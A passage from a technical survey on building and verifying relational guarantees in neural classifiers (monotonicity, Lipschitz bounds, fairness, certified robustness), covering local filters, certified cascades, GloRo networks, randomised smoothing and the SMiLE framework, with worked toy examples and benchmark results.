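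The layer can also enforce monotonicity in a single feature with a manageable amount of computation. If incomes come in 100 bands, the layer can run the network on the same application with the applicant's income band and every lower one, then return the highest "accept" score. That score never falls as income rises, and it equals the network's own score if the network was already monotone in income. This takes at most 100 runs. With three such features, it takes up to a million, because the layer has to check every combination of equal or lower values.

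Computer scientists study such procedures under the name of local filters. A local filter answers a question about x by looking up f at several points, and its answers must together form one function with the required property, whatever the order of the questions. If f has the property, the filter returns f unchanged. For functions on d yes-or-no features, where changing one feature may change the score by at most 1, a simple filter is

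g(x) = the smallest value of f(z) + (number of features in which x and z differ), over all z

For each fixed z, this sum changes by at most 1 when one feature of x changes, so the smallest sum also changes by at most 1. If f already satisfies the bound, no sum is smaller than f(x), which is the sum for z = x, so g = f. However, the filter has to look up f on all 2ᵈ inputs to compute a single output.

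Jha and Raskhodnikova began the study of filters for this kind of bound, called a Lipschitz property, in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. On a grid with n values for each of d features, their filter takes time of the order of (log n + 1)ᵈ. With five features, as in an ACAS Xu network, and 100 values each, the grid has 10 billion points and the filter takes about 26,000 steps (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors).

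The exponential growth in d is unavoidable. *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions* (Awasthi, Jha and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for sufficiently large d, every filter for Lipschitz or monotone functions on d yes-or-no features sometimes needs at least 2^(0.009d) lookups, even if it is allowed to alter compliant functions slightly. That formula gives 512 lookups for 1,000 features and more than 10²⁶ for 10,000. The proof uses the fact that a filter must give the same answer for any two functions that agree at every point it looks up. The impossibility argument for correction layers uses the same fact, with x as the only point.

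A filter can use fewer lookups if its guarantee is weaker. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) considers functions with values between 0 and r, where one step in a feature may change the value by at most 1. It gives a filter whose number of lookups grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to r, and shows that no filter can do much better. For a score between 0 and 1, r is 4 if one step may change the score by at most a quarter, and 100 if it may change it by at most a hundredth. The filter is therefore practical mainly where the bound is loose. In exchange for using fewer lookups, it allows a very small probability that its answers break the bound.

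These lower bounds apply to filters that use no information about f except the values they look up. A method that uses the network's weights may need far less work.

### Accepting needless changes

Without the third condition, enforcement is easy, because a layer that returns the same scores for every input makes any network robust, monotone and fair. Awasthi and colleagues mention a slightly less crude filter, which responds to every input with the average of f at two opposite corners of the input space.

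A better method, already seen with the superclass rule, is to enforce a stricter non-relational rule. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that implies the intended one. For a classifier, engineers could choose a simple reference function h whose scores differ by at most ε/2 between nearby inputs, and have the layer move each of the network's scores to within ε/4 of h's. Scores at nearby inputs then differ by at most ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε. The rule "stay within ε/4 of h(x)" is non-relational, so the layer needs only x and f(x). But the layer also changes the scores of robust networks that differ from h by more than ε/4, including those that differ because h is wrong. Because the corrected scores must stay close to h's, the network can improve on h only slightly.

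### Cascades and votes

A system can make the same mistake even when all its parts are sound, as researchers found when they combined several certified classifiers. For an input x, a certified classifier returns a label and, where it can, a certificate that no input within a given radius of x gets a different label. Because certificates are often missing, the researchers arranged several classifiers in a cascade, which tries them in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate, or the last classifier's answer if none does. The cascade presents that classifier's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade.

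*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a cascade's certificates can be false. Its counterexample has two models and two nearby inputs, x and x′. At x, the first model has no certificate, so the cascade returns the second model's certified label. At x′, the first model has a certificate for a different label, so the cascade returns that label. Each certificate is true of its own model, but the cascade changes models between the two inputs.

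The toy task makes this concrete, with a radius of 100 metres:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Turn" up to 2.10 km, then "go on" | "Turn" below 1.90 km, then "go on" |
| At 1.98 km | "Turn", certified | "Go on", no certificate |
| At 2.05 km | "Turn", no certificate | "Go on", certified |

The cascade tries A first. The cascade returns "turn" at 1.98 km and "go on" at 2.05 km, both with certificates, although the distances are only 70 metres apart. A certifies "turn" up to 2.00 km and "go on" beyond 2.20 km, and B certifies "go on" in between, so the cascade certifies its answer at every distance. Only a constant classifier could be robust at every distance, and this cascade is not constant.

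Mangal and colleagues then searched for such pairs in cascades published by other researchers. For one cascade trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found a nearby input with a different label for 88.87 per cent of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. Another cascade correctly classified and certified 96.33 per cent of test images, but only 11.17 per cent of test images were classified correctly and withstood the search. By contrast, the best single model in that cascade had sound certificates for 95.54 per cent.

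Violations were much rarer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where they affected between 3 and 18 per cent of the certified images. The share of images that survived the search was lower than the share the best single model could certify in seven of the eight digit cascades, but higher in all seven CIFAR-10 cascades. This does not show that the CIFAR-10 cascades were better, because a search can miss violations and so gives only an upper limit on robustness.

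Mangal and colleagues also give a way of combining the same models that keeps the certificates true. Each model has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the label with the greatest total weight wins. The ensemble issues a certificate only if

certified weight for the winner > weight of all uncertified models + certified weight for any one rival

Within the radius, the certified models cannot change their labels. In the worst case, all the uncertified models switch to the strongest rival label, and the inequality ensures that the winning label stays ahead. In the toy example with equal weights, the winning label's certified weight at 2.05 km is at most 0.5. The uncertified weight is also 0.5, so the ensemble issues no certificate there.

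Voting withholds certificates that might be false, but it does not repair the ensemble's predictions, which still change somewhere. It can withhold them because the models' certificates contain information about neighbouring inputs that plain scores lack. In a thought experiment, three models that are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images reach 75 together, because two of the models certify each of those 75 images. With real models the gain may be small, since they have to be diverse enough to cover different images and similar enough to agree on them. Mangal and colleagues found that balance difficult to achieve on realistic data.

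### Why strict global robustness is too strict

In its strict form, global robustness requires any two inputs within δ of each other to get the same class. As with the consistency rule, only constant classifiers satisfy this on a connected input space, because a chain of steps, each no longer than δ, links any two inputs.

The chains are short for images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, one can turn any image into any other by moving every pixel a fixed fraction of the way at each step. One of the radii in the CIFAR-10 experiments above allows each pixel to change by 8/255, so 32 steps are enough to turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog. Most of the images in between are blends that no camera would produce, but a rule about the whole input space applies to them too.

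The argument fails if the space has gaps wider than δ. Athavale and colleagues describe earlier methods for verifying fairness that divide the inputs by categorical features, such as type of employment, and compare only inputs in the same part. The prediction may then change between parts but not within one, which is too rigid for a classifier whose decisions also depend on continuous quantities such as distance. The three weaker versions mentioned earlier allow the prediction to change within a part.

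**Bounded score change** allows predictions to change but limits how fast each score can change to a constant rate K. If the top class at x leads every other class by more than 2Kδ, the prediction cannot change within δ, because the top score can fall by at most Kδ and any other score can rise by at most Kδ. In the toy classifier, K is 1 per kilometre. At 1.5 km "turn" leads by 1, so the prediction stays the same for any move of less than 500 metres in either direction. It switches at exactly 2 km.

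**Abstention** adds an extra class, often written ⊥, for inputs too close to a boundary. Nearby inputs must not get two different ordinary classes, but one of them may get ⊥. If the scores obey the bound above, abstaining wherever the lead is at most Kδ is enough to ensure this. For the toy classifier and a distance of 100 metres, that means abstaining from 1.95 to 2.05 km, so any "turn" is more than 100 metres from any "go on". The abstaining step relies on knowing K, although it looks like a correction layer that enforces a relational property. It also makes constant classifiers with a small lead abstain unnecessarily.

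**Confidence thresholds** exempt inputs on which the classifier is unsure. The formula e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ)) converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the highest of these numbers. The original definition by Athavale and colleagues requires two inputs within δ of each other to get the same class if the confidence at one of them exceeds a threshold τ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) calls this version asymmetric and introduces a symmetric one, which applies only if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs.

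Their one-dimensional example satisfies the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. A classifier has the scores x and 0, so it predicts class 0 for positive x and class 1 for negative x. Its confidence reaches 0.75 at about x = ±1.1. Let τ be 0.75 and δ be 1.5. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails because x = 1.1 is confidently classified as class 0, while x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is classified as class 1 with a confidence of about 0.6.

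The symmetric version suits a system that passes unsure cases to a person, because such a system never acts on the answer at −0.4. If the system must act on every answer, as a collision avoidance system must, only the asymmetric version protects a confident answer from changing to a different one. Both versions hold trivially if no input exceeds the confidence threshold. Dividing all scores by a large enough number can cause this, because it lowers confidence everywhere without changing any prediction. A claim that a classifier satisfies either version should therefore include the share of realistic inputs on which the classifier is confident.

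### When a correction breaks robustness

A layer that enforces a non-relational rule can destroy a relational property that the network already had. Suppose a network for the toy task always scores "go on" at 2 and "turn" at 1. Its scores are constant, so it satisfies every robustness requirement above. But it breaks the proximity rule, so a layer swaps the two scores at distances up to 1.5 km. Both scores now jump by 1 at 1.5 km, so no bound K on their rate of change can hold.

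The two requirements are compatible in this case, since the original toy classifier meets both with K = 1. In other cases, no classifier can meet both. Suppose "turn" must outscore "go on" by at least 1 at distances up to 1.5 km, and "go on" must outscore "turn" by at least 1 from 1.6 km. The difference between the scores must then change by 2 within 100 metres, a rate of 20 per kilometre. If each score may change by at most 5 per kilometre, the difference can change by at most 10 per kilometre, so no classifier meets both requirements.

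Where the requirements are compatible, a gentler correction avoids the jump by starting before the edge. Let L(x) be the lead of "turn" over "go on", which is negative if "go on" is ahead, and let D(x) be the distance from x to the region where "turn" must win. The layer replaces the lead with

the larger of L(x) and m − K · D(x)

where m is a small safety margin and K is the permitted change of the lead per kilometre. Inside the region D(x) is 0, so "turn" leads by at least m. If the network's own lead changes by at most K per kilometre, so does the corrected one, because both quantities in the formula do. A network that already respects this bound and the margin passes through unchanged.

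For the constant network above, with m = 0.2 and K = 1, the corrected lead is 0.2 at 1.5 km and falls to 0 at 1.7 km. Removing the jump therefore makes the aircraft turn for 200 metres more than the rule demands. The method still needs only x and f(x), but it can only preserve a bound on the lead that the network already satisfies before correction.

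## Building a relational property into the classifier

The gentler correction at the end of the previous section preserves a limit on how fast the lead can change, but only if the network already has one. A designer can impose such a limit by restricting what the network's layers can compute. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, because it concerns a correction that must work for every network.

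### Properties that survive stacking

A network is a stack of layers, so the designer needs a property that holds for the whole stack whenever it holds for every layer. Monotonicity is one such property. Suppose two layers each take one number and return one, and neither layer's output ever falls when its input rises. If the first layer's input rises, its output rises or stays the same, and so does the second layer's output.

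A limit on steepness is another. A function h is K-Lipschitz if

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the first layer is 2-Lipschitz and the second is 3-Lipschitz, the first at most doubles the distance between two inputs and the second at most triples the result. The stack is therefore 6-Lipschitz.

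Switching between models can break either property. For example, one network may have constant scores that favour "turn", and another may have constant scores that favour "go on". Both are smooth, but a program that uses the first up to 2 km and the second beyond that has a jump at 2 km. The certified cascades failed for the same reason. A ReLU also switches, between 0 and z, but at z = 0, where the two are equal, so there is no jump. Taking the larger of two scores is also safe, because the switch happens where the scores are equal. If both scores are K-Lipschitz, so is the larger one, and if neither ever falls, the larger one never does.

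### Exact invariance

The easiest relational properties to build in require the classifier to give exactly the same answer for certain inputs. A loan classifier might have to give the same decision regardless of the applicant's sex, and a satellite photograph classifier might have to give the same label when the photograph is rotated by 90 degrees. Three designs guarantee such a property whatever the classifier's weights.

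One is to leave a feature out. A network that never receives the applicant's sex cannot respond to it.

Another method is to replace each input with a fixed representative of its group before running the network. For the photographs, a program can produce the four rotated versions, list each version's pixel values row by row, and keep the version whose list comes first in numerical order. The network then gets the same input for every rotation of a photograph.

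The third design averages the network's scores over all four rotations, like the earlier average over the values of a sensitive attribute. Turning the photograph changes the order of the four results but not their average. This works because the quarter turns form a finite group, which means that two turns in succession equal another turn in the set and every turn can be undone. Averaging takes four runs of the network, while the second design, which uses a representative, takes one. But two almost identical photographs can have very different representatives, so the second design can introduce jumps in the scores that averaging avoids.

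Representatives can also enforce the mirror rule for ACAS Xu. If the intruder is on the left, the program reflects the encounter, runs the network and reflects the advisory back. However, the mirror rule conflicts with rule 4 in some symmetrical encounters. Suppose a slower intruder is exactly straight ahead, flying the same way, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". This encounter is its own mirror image, so the advisory must be too, and "clear of conflict" is the only advisory that is. But rule 4 forbids that advisory when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead. No classifier can satisfy both rules, so engineers have to exempt exactly symmetrical encounters from the mirror rule, for instance by having the program always advise a right turn in them.

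These designs need an equivalence relation, which divides the inputs into separate groups. "Is a rotation of" is an equivalence relation, but "is within 100 metres of" is not, because it isn't transitive: 1.9 km and 2.1 km are each within 100 metres of 2.0 km, but not of each other. If every two distances within 100 metres of each other had to share a representative, the chains of small steps from the previous section would give all distances the same one, and the classifier would be constant. Rounding to the nearest 100 metres creates separate groups, but it still puts some nearby distances in different ones. For example, 1.94 km rounds to 1.9 km and 1.96 km rounds to 2.0 km.

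Averaging the scores over all distances within 100 metres of x produces answers that change slowly with x, but they still aren't equal, because the window moves with x. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving x by d metres replaces a fraction d/200 of the window, so the average changes by at most d/200. This holds for any network, however erratic its scores, and randomised smoothing, discussed below, relies on the same effect.

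Exact invariance can also be too weak for its purpose. A model that leaves out a protected attribute can still use features that correlate with it. Suppose 80 per cent of one ethnic group and 10 per cent of another live in a certain district, and a bank's model refuses everyone from that district and accepts everyone else. Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity always get the same answer, yet the model refuses 80 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other.

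### Monotone networks

Suppose the score for "accept" must never fall as income rises. A designer can ensure this by keeping every weight applied to income, or to a value that depends on income, at zero or above. Since a ReLU never falls as its input rises, a rise in income then cannot lower any later value in the network. To keep a weight from becoming negative during training, the program can train an unrestricted number θ and use θ² as the weight. Debts can enter the first layer with weights of either sign, because the rule only concerns income. If a feature such as missed payments must lower the score, the network can take its negative as the input.

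If every unit is a ReLU, sign constraints exclude more classifiers than they need to. Summing ReLUs with positive weights produces a curve that never gets flatter as income rises. An extra 1,000 a year would then raise a rich applicant's score at least as much as a poor applicant's, although lenders probably expect the opposite. Including units that compute min(0, z) removes this restriction, because those units rise at first and then level off.

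Francobaldi and colleagues list several published designs that constrain the weights or the activation functions (the non-linear functions that the units apply). Another option is to limit how steeply the score can change. If a score changes by at most K for each unit of income, adding K times the income gives a score that never falls as income rises, because the added term rises at least as fast as the original score can drop. A bank that cares about decisions should apply any of these designs to the "accept" score minus the "refuse" score, as with the rules discussed earlier.

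### Multiplying the layer bounds

The designer has to know K for the last design and for robustness. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants and applies ReLUs. The constants cancel when one compares two inputs, and ReLUs never increase a distance. The layer's Lipschitz bound is therefore the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

Take a network with two inputs and two layers. The first layer doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The second layer halves the first number and triples the second:

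- W₁ = [2, 0; 0, 1], with spectral norm 2
- W₂ = [½, 0; 0, 3], with spectral norm 3

The product of the norms is 6, but the whole network multiplies the first number by at most 1 and the second by at most 3, so its true Lipschitz constant is 3. The product is too high because the two layers stretch different directions the most. It is always a valid upper bound, but in a deep network these overestimates multiply, which makes the resulting guarantees far too small.

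Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm brings the product of the norms down to 1. In this example, the network's true constant then falls to ½, so the network is at most half as steep as the bound permits. Orthogonal matrices avoid this gap because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, which makes the product of their norms exact.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, describe three ways to obtain such matrices. The first adds a penalty to the training objective that is zero only for orthogonal matrices. The penalty pulls the weights in the right direction but may not get them all the way, so the guarantee is not exact. The second computes the matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For a layer with two units, the formula can be a rotation through an angle a:

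W = [cos a, sin a; −sin a, cos a]

The layer never stretches its input, whatever value training gives a. The third trains the matrix itself but keeps each step on the curved set of orthogonal matrices.

ReLUs cause a different kind of waste by replacing negative numbers with 0, which shrinks many distances. Designers often instead use an activation function that sorts the numbers in small groups, which only changes their order. Brau and colleagues report a proof that networks with this activation can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, though the proof measures distance by the largest change in any input rather than by Euclidean length. It is unknown whether a similar result holds for functions with several outputs.

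Some common components have no Lipschitz bound. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, are an example because they multiply parts of the input by other parts. Even the simple product x² has a slope that grows without limit as x grows. Researchers have built replacements that have bounds, for example by comparing parts of the input by distance instead of multiplying them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

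### From a margin to a certificate

Let M be the margin at x, meaning the top score minus the second-highest score. If the vector of scores is K-Lipschitz, changing the input by at most ε moves the vector by at most Kε. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each moves by t, the vector moves by √(t² + t²) = √2 · t and the gap shrinks by 2t. A movement of Kε can therefore shrink the gap by at most √2 · Kε, and the prediction cannot change as long as

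ε < M / (√2 · K)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The test in the previous section limits each score separately and requires a lead of more than 2Kε. The bound on the whole vector therefore gives a radius about 41 per cent larger.

A margin does not indicate how robust a classifier is unless K is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary network with 56 layers had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable within that radius, so the label may still be wrong.

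Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn this test into part of the classifier, which they call a GloRo network. It has one more class, the abstention class ⊥ from the previous section. If j is the top class and Kᵢ limits how fast the score of class i can change, the score for ⊥ is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε, over all classes i other than j

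The score y⊥ is the strongest rival class's current score plus the most that the top class's lead over that rival can shrink under an input change within ε. If y⊥ is the highest score, the network abstains. Otherwise, no input change within ε can alter the original network's prediction.

In the toy classifier, both scores change by at most 1 per kilometre. With ε = 0.1 km, the score for ⊥ is the losing score plus 0.2. At 1.5 km, "turn" scores 1.5 and ⊥ scores 0.7, so the network answers "turn". At 1.95 km, "turn" scores 1.05 and ⊥ scores 1.15, so the network abstains, as it does everywhere from 1.9 to 2.1 km.

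Building the network with ε/2 is enough to keep inputs with different ordinary answers at least ε apart. Each input that gets an ordinary answer is then more than ε/2 from the boundary between the classes, so two inputs with different ordinary answers are more than ε apart. With ε/2 = 50 metres, the toy network abstains only on inputs from 1.95 to 2.05 km, the same interval as in the previous section.

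The extra class also simplifies training. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary training penalises the network whenever it abstains. Training can reduce this penalty by increasing the margin or by reducing the Lipschitz bounds, which the program recomputes from the current weights.

A network can be steep far from any data and gentle near it, so a bound for the whole input space can be looser than a local one. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove that, for any finite set of points that a classifier can certify with local bounds, another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them with a single global bound. Their proof constructs a function that rises steadily with the distance from the nearest boundary between differently labelled points. It does not show that training will find such a function.

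The guarantee also depends on how the program computes the norms. The usual procedure, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early gives a K that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large. According to Brau and colleagues, a formal analysis found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, a certifier certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images as robust, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on a large share of them. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error.

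### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The smallest ε in common use is 36/255, or about 0.141, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A network with K = 1 needs a margin of 0.2 to certify an image at this ε. Within this radius, an attacker can change one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 36 of its 255 levels, or all of them by about 0.65 of a level each, a change too small for a person to notice.

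Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced a network called BRONet, which computes its orthogonal matrices from free parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the matrices orthogonal during training itself and replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image, which cannot stretch anything. Hu and colleagues report these results for both networks, in per cent:

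| Test | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
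| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

Certified accuracy has improved steadily. A 2021 design certified 61.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius without generated images, 12 points less than LipNeXt. Adding training images generated by another model helps about as much as a new architecture does. According to Brau and colleagues, one study found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains of this kind will require increasingly large training sets.

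Results are weaker on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 57.0 per cent and certified 41.2 per cent of images at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training images, certified 40.7 per cent. LipNeXt's lead is small for a network more than 20 times the size, although it was trained without generated images. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model, which certified 22.4 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. Training for the larger radius also reduced accuracy on unchanged images, to 41.0 per cent.

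A certificate also applies only to the kind of distance it uses. If an attacker may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 levels, the Euclidean change can reach 1.74, about 12 times the smallest radius in the table. Lai and colleagues report that BRONet classified only 21.0 per cent of images correctly under such attacks. Networks trained for this kind of change certified about 35 per cent of images, but classified only around 50 per cent of unchanged images correctly.

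LipNeXt shows how rounding can affect a guarantee by construction. It approximates each training step along the orthogonal matrices with a short formula, so the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, and the program corrects them at the end of each pass through the data. It also trains in low-precision arithmetic. The theorem therefore applies to an ideal network that the real one closely approximates. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, not just the final check.

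### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can build a new classifier, G, around any classifier F, whereas a Lipschitz network needs special layers. To classify x, G makes many noisy copies of it, runs F on each and returns the most frequent class. The noise added to each coordinate of x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Averaging over this noise makes the class probabilities change slowly as x changes, even where F itself jumps.

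Let p_A be the probability that F returns the winning class A when it receives a noisy version of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Ψ⁻¹(p) be the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p, so that Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1. For any F, moving the input by a distance r changes Ψ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ for each class. In the worst case, the value for A falls by r/σ while the value for B rises by r/σ, so the two can only meet when 2r/σ equals the gap between them. This gives the certified radius:

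radius = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

At 1.5 km, with σ = 0.5 km, the toy classifier predicts "turn" whenever the noisy distance is below 2 km, which is one standard deviation above 1.5. So p_A is 0.841, p_B is 0.159, and the radius is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5 km, exactly the distance to the boundary. For classifiers with more complicated boundaries, the radius can be smaller than the distance at which G's prediction changes.

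The method is consistent with the impossibility proof because it runs the network on other inputs and can change the answers of classifiers that were already robust. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but the added noise also hides more of the image's content, so F makes more mistakes.

For a large network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. A program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower limit that holds with high confidence, often 99.9 per cent. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, the limits are as follows:

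| Runs, all for class A | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds only about 0.3 to the radius. Hu and colleagues report that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that most experiments therefore use at most 1,000 test images. At 10,000 runs per image, certifying the output of a camera that takes 30 images a second would require 300,000 runs a second, while the margin test, which uses one run per image, would require 30.

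Hu and colleagues also object that a certificate with an error rate of up to 0.1 per cent is unsuitable where security is critical. This objection seems weaker than the one about computation, because when the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of runs lowers the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Unlike a Lipschitz design, smoothing also needs no access to the weights and works with attention layers. But its probabilistic guarantee applies to each certificate separately, so if a system issues millions of certificates, some are likely to be false unless the error rate is very low.

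### SMiLE: a trainable box

Each design so far handles only one kind of rule. But SMiLE, a framework by Francobaldi and colleagues, handles any rule that fits their template described earlier, including global robustness, individual fairness and monotonicity.

SMiLE splits a network into a backbone, which can be large, and a linear output layer. The backbone turns the input x into a short list of numbers called the embedding, which had eight entries in the experiments. Two small auxiliary models also receive x and return a lower and an upper limit for each entry. These limits form a box. If an entry lies outside its limits, the network moves it to the nearer limit before the output layer uses it.

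The backbone can therefore affect the output only within the box. To check a rule, a solver can search for two inputs that satisfy the rule's condition, and a point in each input's box, for which the two outputs break the rule. This search requires two copies of the small models but not the backbone. If no such case exists, the rule holds whatever the backbone computes, so engineers could retrain only the backbone without needing a new proof.

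A one-dimensional example shows how much freedom this leaves the backbone. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is also the output, and the rule is that it may change by at most 0.5 between inputs 100 metres apart. Let the limits lie a distance w above and below a straight line that falls by 1 per kilometre. In the worst case, one output is at the top of its box and the other is at the bottom, so they differ by 0.1 + 2w, and the rule holds if w is at most 0.2. The previous section reached a similar result by keeping the scores close to a fixed reference function. SMiLE learns the reference function and the width of the band from data, but the output still has to stay in the band.

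For monotonicity, the band has zero width. The rule also covers two equal inputs, and since neither output may be greater than the other, the outputs must be equal. The search may choose a different point in the box for each input, so it finds a violation unless every point in the box gives the same output. Once the search proves that no violation exists, the small auxiliary models determine the answer without influence from the backbone. This is an extreme case of what Francobaldi and colleagues call over-enforcement, where the box method rules out networks that satisfy the rule.

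### Training and repair

Training has three phases. Pretraining fits the backbone and both limits to the data so that all three give reasonable outputs and the lower limit does not cross the upper one. If the limits cross, most of the training signal disappears and training fails.

In the main phase, the solver looks for a violating pair, and the program adds a penalty for it to the training objective. The weight of this penalty grows as long as the violation remains. The program records which limits the pair touches as well as its numeric values, because a tiny shift in a limit could otherwise exclude those values while leaving an almost identical violation in place.

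In the final phase, repair, the program stops using the data and changes the weights as little as it can to remove the violation the solver has found. It then searches again and repeats the process. An earlier version of SMiLE, for non-relational rules, repaired only the output layer. According to Francobaldi and colleagues, this failed for relational rules because the boxes grew large so that they constrained the backbone less. The solver then picked points at opposite corners, and the output layer could bring the outputs for those points together only by becoming almost constant. The new version therefore shrinks the boxes as well.

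A complete search for a violation can take a long time, so the solver starts with a short time limit and doubles it whenever it finds neither a violation nor a proof that none exists. The guarantee holds only if the last search produces such a proof. Unlike the orthogonal layers, SMiLE does not guarantee in advance that training will end with a compliant network.

### What the experiments found

The experiments ended with a proof of no violation for all 39 networks. The networks were small and ran on a laptop-class processor, so the result is encouraging but provides little evidence about large models.

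For robustness, the task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The rule limited how much the single output score could change when every pixel changed by up to a given amount. The comparison was with CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to be robust near its training examples and then calculates a separate certificate for each new image. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, a tenth of the full brightness range, the results were:

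| | Ordinary network | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 99.60% | 99.60% | 95.87% |
| Correct under attack | 66.80% | 99.30% | 92.17% |
| Correct and certified | 0% | 99.00% | 90.57% |
| Time to predict and certify the test set | 0.02 s, without certificates | 11.20 s | 0.03 s |

SMiLE's certified accuracy is less impressive than it looks. About a tenth of MNIST digits are zeros, so a classifier that always answers "not zero" is right about 90 per cent of the time, and no attack can change its answer. At a perturbation of 0.01, SMiLE reached 97.57 per cent, clearly better than that baseline but below CROWN-IBP's 99.90 per cent.

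The difference in speed comes from the global proof. Suppose the proof establishes that the score changes by at most 1 between any two images that differ by no more than 0.1 in every pixel. A positive score means "zero" and a negative one means "not zero". If a new image scores 1.7, every image within 0.1 of it scores at least 0.7, so the answer stays the same. If it scores 0.6, the system issues a warning. Each image needs only one comparison, whereas CROWN-IBP must compute how much the score can change near that particular image. Like the monitors for non-relational rules, the check uses a single answer, but it can guarantee that neighbouring answers match because the proof already covers every pair.

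The monotonicity tests used the function y = x + α · sin(ωx), which rises overall but falls in places when α and ω are large. The networks had to fit data from this function with outputs that never decrease. They explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variation in the data. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no non-decreasing function can follow the curve where it falls. The backbone has no influence on a network with a proof of this kind, so these results reflect only the small auxiliary models, each with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs.

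For fairness, the rule limited how much the output could change when a person's race changed and nothing else did. The researchers used the COMPAS dataset, a second dataset on law school admissions and a third on crime rates. They compared SMiLE with CertiFair, which penalises unfairness during training but does not guarantee such a limit. SMiLE's networks were more accurate than CertiFair's, and changing race in the test data generally changed their outputs less.

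The loosest limit for law school admissions allowed race to change the score by 5, enough to raise the estimated probability of admission from 8 to 92 per cent. Leaving race out of the input would reduce the change to zero, with no search or repair. SMiLE is more useful for rules that can't be met by removing a feature, such as one that also allows small differences in the other features.

If the solver runs out of time before finding a violation or proving that none exists, SMiLE returns an upper bound on how badly the network can break the rule. Engineers can accept that bound, retrain, or use a verifier that also examines the backbone.

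## Verifying a trained classifier: one execution or several

A verifier that examines every unit of a network can work on any trained classifier, even one that was not designed to be verified. Verifiers for non-relational properties, which concern a single execution, have improved steadily since Reluplex, while those for relational properties, which compare two executions, have lagged behind, although both problems belong to the same complexity class.

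### Proving a rule about single answers

The ranges that fast verifiers use come from bound propagation, which works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. Athavale and colleagues use a small network that shows how it works. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

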